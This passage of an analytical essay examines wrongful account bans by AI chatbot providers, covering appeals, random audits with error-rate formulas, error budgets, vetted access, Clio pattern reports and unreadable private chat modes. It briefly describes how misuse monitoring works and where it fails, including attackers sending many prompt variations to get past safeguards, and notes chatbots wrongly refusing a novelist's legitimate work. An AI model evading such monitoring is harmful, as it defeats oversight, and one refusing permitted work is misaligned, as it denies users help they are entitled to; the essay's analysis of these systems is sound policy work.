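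Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes a deadline for deciding appeals from users who may have lost access by mistake. OpenAI promises to respond "as promptly as possible", and Anthropic has warned users that its replies are taking longer than normal. Yet Anthropic aims to answer within seven business days when security professionals apply to its *Cyber Verification Program*, which gives approved applicants more freedom.

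If each day of a ban does equal harm, cutting the wait for an appeal decision from 28 days to seven removes three-quarters of the harm for users who appeal and win. Faster decisions require enough staff to clear the backlog, but reviewers don't have to read more for each appeal. There also needs to be a consequence when the provider misses the deadline. Restoring the account automatically seems right for a suspected spammer but dangerous for a suspected attacker.

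Returning a banned user's data is probably the easiest safeguard to provide, and the novelist would get her drafts back even if she lost her appeal. Anthropic lets banned users log in to export their data or delete their accounts, though it may restrict the export for some violations. OpenAI's help page on deactivated accounts explains how to appeal but does not mention an export. In the OpenAI forum thread *Account Deactivated*, a user with "years of work" in a banned account asks for at least the data back after an automated rejection. The support team suggests appealing again.

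A provider has good reason not to return abuse images or malware. But if it also withholds the flagged conversation, it may deprive the novelist of her best evidence, so whoever decides her appeal should read that conversation in full.

### Random audits

All the safeguards so far could be in place without anyone knowing how many bans are wrong. Appeals cannot supply the number, because fewer than four in 100 of Anthropic's bans in early 2026 led to one. An audit could work like this:

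1. The provider lists every ban in a given period, whether or not the user appealed.
2. Outside auditors draw a sample at random.
3. Outside judges read each case without knowing whether the user appealed or how an appeal ended.
4. They record the ban as correct, wrong or impossible to decide.
5. The auditors publish the three shares with their margins of error, whatever the result.

The required sample size depends on the expected error rate *p* and the margin *m*:

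```
n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²
```

To measure an error rate of 5% to within one percentage point, auditors need to check 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01², or about 1,800 bans. The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, which means that if auditors repeated the audit many times, about 95% of the ranges they calculated would contain the true rate.

The total number of bans hardly affects the precision of the estimated error rate, as long as it is much larger than the sample. If auditors had found that 5% of such a sample from Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in early 2026 were wrong, they would have estimated 570,000 wrongful bans, with a range of about 456,000 to 684,000. Estimates based on the appeal figures alone ranged from 42,000 to 1.2 million.

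The sample of 10,000 bans suggested earlier would be enough to estimate any error rate to within one percentage point, which is too coarse if errors are rare. Estimating an error rate of 0.5% to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 19,000 bans.

A single random sample of all bans can also include too few of the people who matter most. In the earlier illustration, 11 million of Anthropic's bans removed fake accounts and 400,000 fell on ordinary people. A random sample of 1,800 bans would include only about 63 on ordinary people. If 10% of those bans were wrong, the margin of error would be more than seven percentage points either way. Auditors should therefore sample each kind of ban separately. Sampling 1,800 bans on ordinary people would reduce the margin to about 1.4 points.

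The judges make mistakes too, and the published margin does not include them. Suppose 1% of bans are wrong, and the judges mistake 5% of correct bans for wrong ones and 20% of wrong bans for correct ones. They would report an error rate of 5.75%, nearly six times the true figure. This is the base-rate problem again, and a larger sample would not help. Auditors can measure the judges' mistakes by mixing in cases with known answers, such as accounts run by the company's own testers. If *r* is the reported rate, *a* the share of correct bans that judges call wrong, and *u* the share of wrong bans they miss, the corrected rate is:

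```
(r − a) / (1 − a − u)
```

Here that is (0.0575 − 0.05) / 0.75, or 1%. Judges will be unable to decide some cases, especially those that depend on what a user intended. If they find 5% of bans wrong and cannot decide another 10%, the error rate before any correction should be reported as a range of 5% to 15%.

An audit of bans would not give the false-positive rate without a count of innocent accounts, and it would not find attackers the scanner missed. If 1 in 100,000 users is planning violence, a random sample of 1,800 unflagged accounts would probably contain none of them, and strangers would have to read 1,800 people's chats to check.

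The audit itself creates a new flow of information, to people the users never chose. That is a real burden, but with a sample of 1,800 it falls on only about 1 in 6,300 of the accounts Anthropic banned. Unlike the original review, the audit is meant to check the company, not the user. Removing names and working inside secure systems would limit the exposure. Letting users opt out would protect them further but could bias the sample. Two judges spending half an hour each on every case would need about 1,800 hours, or roughly one person's working year.

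Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published such an audit. In the closest work, Tamkin and colleagues had an AI model score a random sample of conversations for concerning content, then compared the scores with those of Anthropic's classifiers. The two agreed fairly well across groups of similar conversations (correlation 0.71), and the comparison led the researchers to the résumé errors. But they treated the model's scores as the truth, studied flags rather than bans, and gave no overall error rate.

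### An error budget

Software engineers use the term *error budget* for the amount of downtime they will accept from a service over a given period. An error budget for misuse flagging would be a published limit on wrongful bans per million users.

Suppose a provider with a billion users bans 2 million of them a year, and an audit finds that 5% of the bans were wrong, give or take one percentage point. That is 100,000 wrongful bans, or 100 per million users, with a range of 80 to 120. If the ceiling is 100 per million, the provider should have to use the top of the range, 120, which puts it over the ceiling. It then has to raise its thresholds, replace some bans with milder sanctions or hire more reviewers. Using the top of the range also gives the provider a reason to pay for a larger audit sample, since a smaller margin of error could bring it under the ceiling without any change in its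 error rate.

One objection is that a budget permits the company to wrong a set number of people. If the budget allows a hundred wrongful bans and the novelist's is the fortieth, the company can't justify her ban by saying it is still within its limit. Her right against false accusation doesn't depend on how many other users have been wrongly banned.

A published ceiling on wrongful bans does not have to excuse carelessness or weaken the rights of people who are wrongly banned. A hospital that publishes a maximum infection rate still requires its surgeons to wash their hands, and a patient who gets an infection is still entitled to treatment. In the same way, a novelist who is wrongly banned would still have a right to reasons, an appeal and her account. A provider already accepts some number of wrongful bans whenever it sets a threshold, and without a published ceiling nobody outside the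 company knows that number.

These replies show that a budget does not create the wrongs, but the objection keeps some force because a budget can weaken the incentive to prevent errors. A provider with 40 errors per million, under a ceiling of 100, may loosen its scanner instead of fixing an error that would cost little to prevent. The budget should therefore fall over time, and the provider should have to correct any error it can prevent at reasonable cost, even when its error rate is below the ceiling. This comes close to Dworkin's standard of giving proper weight to the injustice of a mistake.

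An average can also hide how unevenly the errors fall. A provider could meet the ceiling of 100 per million even if all 100,000 wrongful bans fell on a million security researchers, one in ten of whom would lose their accounts. Separate limits for groups at higher risk of wrongful bans would prevent this, though the provider would first have to learn who belongs to them. The budget should count pauses and strict limits as well as bans, or a provider could meet it by relabelling bans as one of the other two.

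Police referrals are serious enough that an outside panel should check all of them rather than a quota. That would be feasible at least at OpenAI, which makes about 200 a quarter.

### Identity checks and vetted access

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out that the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from a defender or an attacker. Vetting users provides evidence about them that the text of the request lacks.

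Suppose 9,900 security professionals and 100 attackers use a chatbot for hacking tasks, and a scanner flags 10% of the professionals and 90% of the attackers. The scanner produces 990 wrong flags and 90 correct ones. If the provider vets 8,000 of the professionals and stops flagging them for this work, the wrong flags fall to 190, and the share of flags that are correct rises from 8% to 32%. The remaining 1,900 professionals each still have a 10% chance of being wrongly flagged, and reviewers may now trust them less because they are not on the approved list. Any attacker who passes the vetting will also no longer be flagged for this work.

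Both companies run programs of this kind, but these mainly reduce blocked requests, and neither company promises fewer wrongful bans. Anthropic says the lowest of its program's three tiers covers defensive work such as malware analysis, and the second covers authorised penetration testing, in which professionals attack a system with its owner's permission. Independent researchers can apply only for the lowest tier. Members normally give up some privacy, because they have to let the company retain their data so that it can watch for misuse.

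OpenAI's Daybreak program requires individuals to have a paid plan and a hardware security key and to pass an identity check. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the check includes a government ID. Vetting also produces mistakes, which can be hard to contest. According to OpenAI, its support staff cannot override a refusal or explain the checks behind it. The company removed some individual members' access after correcting a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to apply again, without guaranteeing approval.

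People outside these programs may also face identity checks. Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* preserves two versions of Anthropic's rules, under which users may have to verify their identity during routine "platform integrity checks". Verification requires a physical government ID and perhaps a live selfie. Persona, an outside company, holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when necessary, for example to decide an appeal. Persona may also use the data to improve its fraud prevention.

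Identity checks make it harder for a banned offender to return and for one person to run many accounts. They also attach a legal name to everything a user has confided, which makes a mistaken referral easier to act on and may deter people from asking sensitive questions. People without suitable documents bear more of the burden, as the complaints from Russian passport holders suggest. The novelist would gain little, because a passport doesn't show that she is writing a novel. Requiring identification from everyone is therefore hard to defend as a way to reduce errors, but voluntary vetting for particular professions can clearly help those who qualify.

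### Reporting patterns instead of people

Anthropic's Clio shows analysts what large numbers of people are doing without showing them individual conversations. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software groups similar summaries and discards groups with too few accounts or conversations. A model then describes each remaining group, and another check removes any description that still contains private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final descriptions. Clio costs about $49 to run on 100,000 conversations.

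Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* describes the anonymised version of Clio, which the company uses for research and general analysis. That version would answer much of the privacy objection if it were the only one. For safety work, however, Anthropic drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace the results back to accounts. These results help the company decide whose conversations to read. They have exposed networks of accounts that produced spam for search engines, and others that resold access to Claude. Anthropic does not automatically ban anyone based on a Clio group alone, which matters because the group may include an innocent user who wrote something similar.

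Even the safety version is poor at finding a lone attacker. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is "not useful" for rare patterns such as a single example of extreme misuse. If a man planning to bomb a station writes much like a hundred thriller writers, Clio may group his conversations with theirs as fiction. A provider that relied only on pattern reports would flag far fewer novelists but would miss most of the people its violence scanner is meant to find. Pattern reports can reasonably replace individual scanning when the misuse needs many accounts, and they are a useful check on classifiers for other kinds of misuse.

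### Chats the provider cannot read

On 13 May 2026, Meta launched Incognito Chat, a mode for talking to its chatbot in WhatsApp and the Meta AI app. According to Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI*, the company does not save the chats, which run in a secure environment that it cannot see into. The information passes only between the user and the model, and Meta does not share it with reviewers, police or courts. Because Meta cannot scan these chats, it cannot wrongly ban the novelist for what she writes in them.

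Safety then depends on the model. Chan (2026), in *Meta launches WhatsApp 'incognito' mode to address privacy concerns for AI chats*, quotes WhatsApp head Will Cathcart as saying the chatbot will steer users towards helpful information, then refuse to answer, and "eventually even just stop interacting". The mode handles only text, so users cannot upload or generate images. The chatbot may still wrongly refuse to answer the novelist or end her conversation, but nobody will visit her as a result.

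The mode reduces detection more than any other safeguard here. The chatbot may refuse to help an attacker, but Meta cannot warn the victim, ban the attacker or notice that fifty accounts are sending the same request. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis notes that a provider that cannot see a conversation cannot step in to prevent harm. Meta also cannot audit the chatbot's mistakes, because it has no record of which refusals were wrong.

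OpenAI is testing an intermediate design for business customers whose data it promises not to retain. Its existing safety systems for these customers judge each interaction separately. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews Private Safety Processing, which looks for risks across several interactions. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI would receive only a narrowly defined safety signal.

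Anthropic introduced 30-day retention for business customers who use its most advanced models because, it says, some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, someone might send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will get past the safeguards. Anthropic has since announced another option, in which the logs stay in the customer's cloud storage. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that flags then go to the customer and that nobody at Anthropic reads them. An employee's flags therefore go to her employer, who may have more power over her than Anthropic does and must find the staff to review them.

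Designs that hide the text from the provider make mistakes harder to correct. If a provider receives a signal that the novelist may be violent but cannot read the chapter, it cannot see the evidence that would clear her. It could respond by making the chatbot more cautious or by asking her to share the conversation. Banning her or referring her to the police would be harder to justify on the signal alone than after reading her chats.
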